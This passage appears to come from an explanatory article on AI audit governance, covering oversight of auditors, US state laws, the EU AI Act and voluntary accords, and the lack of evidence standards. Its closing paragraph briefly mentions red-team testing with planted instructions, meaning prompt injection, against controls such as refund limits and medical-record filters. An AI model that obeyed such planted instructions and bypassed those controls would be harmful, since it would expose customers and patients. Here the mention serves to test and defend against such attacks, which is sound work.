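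Somebody also has to be able to discipline bad auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke accreditation. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, lists similar tools for bodies that oversee AI assessors, including regular competence tests, public registers, peer review, a complaints process and published disciplinary outcomes. With a public register, the retailer could check before signing a contract whether an auditor had approved controls that later proved not to exist.

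### What the law requires of an audit

Several US states now regulate AI audits or auditors. Most of these laws concern auditors' qualifications or the developers of the most powerful models, so they would do little for the retailer's customers.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier AI developers | An audit by qualified independent professionals every year from 2028, covering assessments of catastrophic risk |
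| California SB 813 | Organisations that want the state to designate them as independent verifiers | They must show expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | They must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Up to five verifiers in a pilot programme | They can assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state |

Kalkar and colleagues point out that SB 813 does not require any company to have its AI system assessed. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, says it is a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. According to CIO Dive, the register under AB 1405 comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. These standards help a buyer judge the auditor, but a well-qualified auditor can still accept too little evidence.

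A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 defined two kinds of audit. One checks whether an AI system or model complies with state law, and the other assesses it against an advanced safety standard. Neither definition specifies how many tests the auditor should run or how many months of records to read.

The same gap appears in other states. Kalkar and colleagues observe that many of the laws and bills acknowledge a lack of standards for assessing AI tools or their verifiers, and refer to existing guidance instead. Their summary of SB 315 covers how often a developer needs an audit and who may carry it out, but includes no test for whether the evidence is sufficient. A federal bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments by licensed verifiers every six months. More frequent assessments would catch changes sooner, but two verifiers could still disagree about the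 same evidence.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office and outside evaluators to assess general-purpose models. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a taskforce to write standards for these evaluations, covering whether results are valid, apply beyond the test and can be reproduced by others. The taskforce would also vet outside evaluators and audit their methods and results, along with those of the AI Office. A separate EU code of practice calls for model developers to undergo independent evaluation, at least if they can find qualified assessors. Brundage and colleagues note that signing the code is voluntary.

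The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so a company that signed it and skipped the outside audit would not be breaking the law.

Legislators have good reason not to set a fixed number of tests in law. A law requiring 300 planted instructions would demand too many for a refund limit enforced in code and far too few for a filter protecting medical records, and new attack methods could soon make the number obsolete. A law could instead require auditors to set a criterion for each claim before testing, and to publish it with the sample size, the assumed attacker and the configuration tested. Two auditors might still choose different criteria, but readers could see the difference and ask each auditor to justify their choice.
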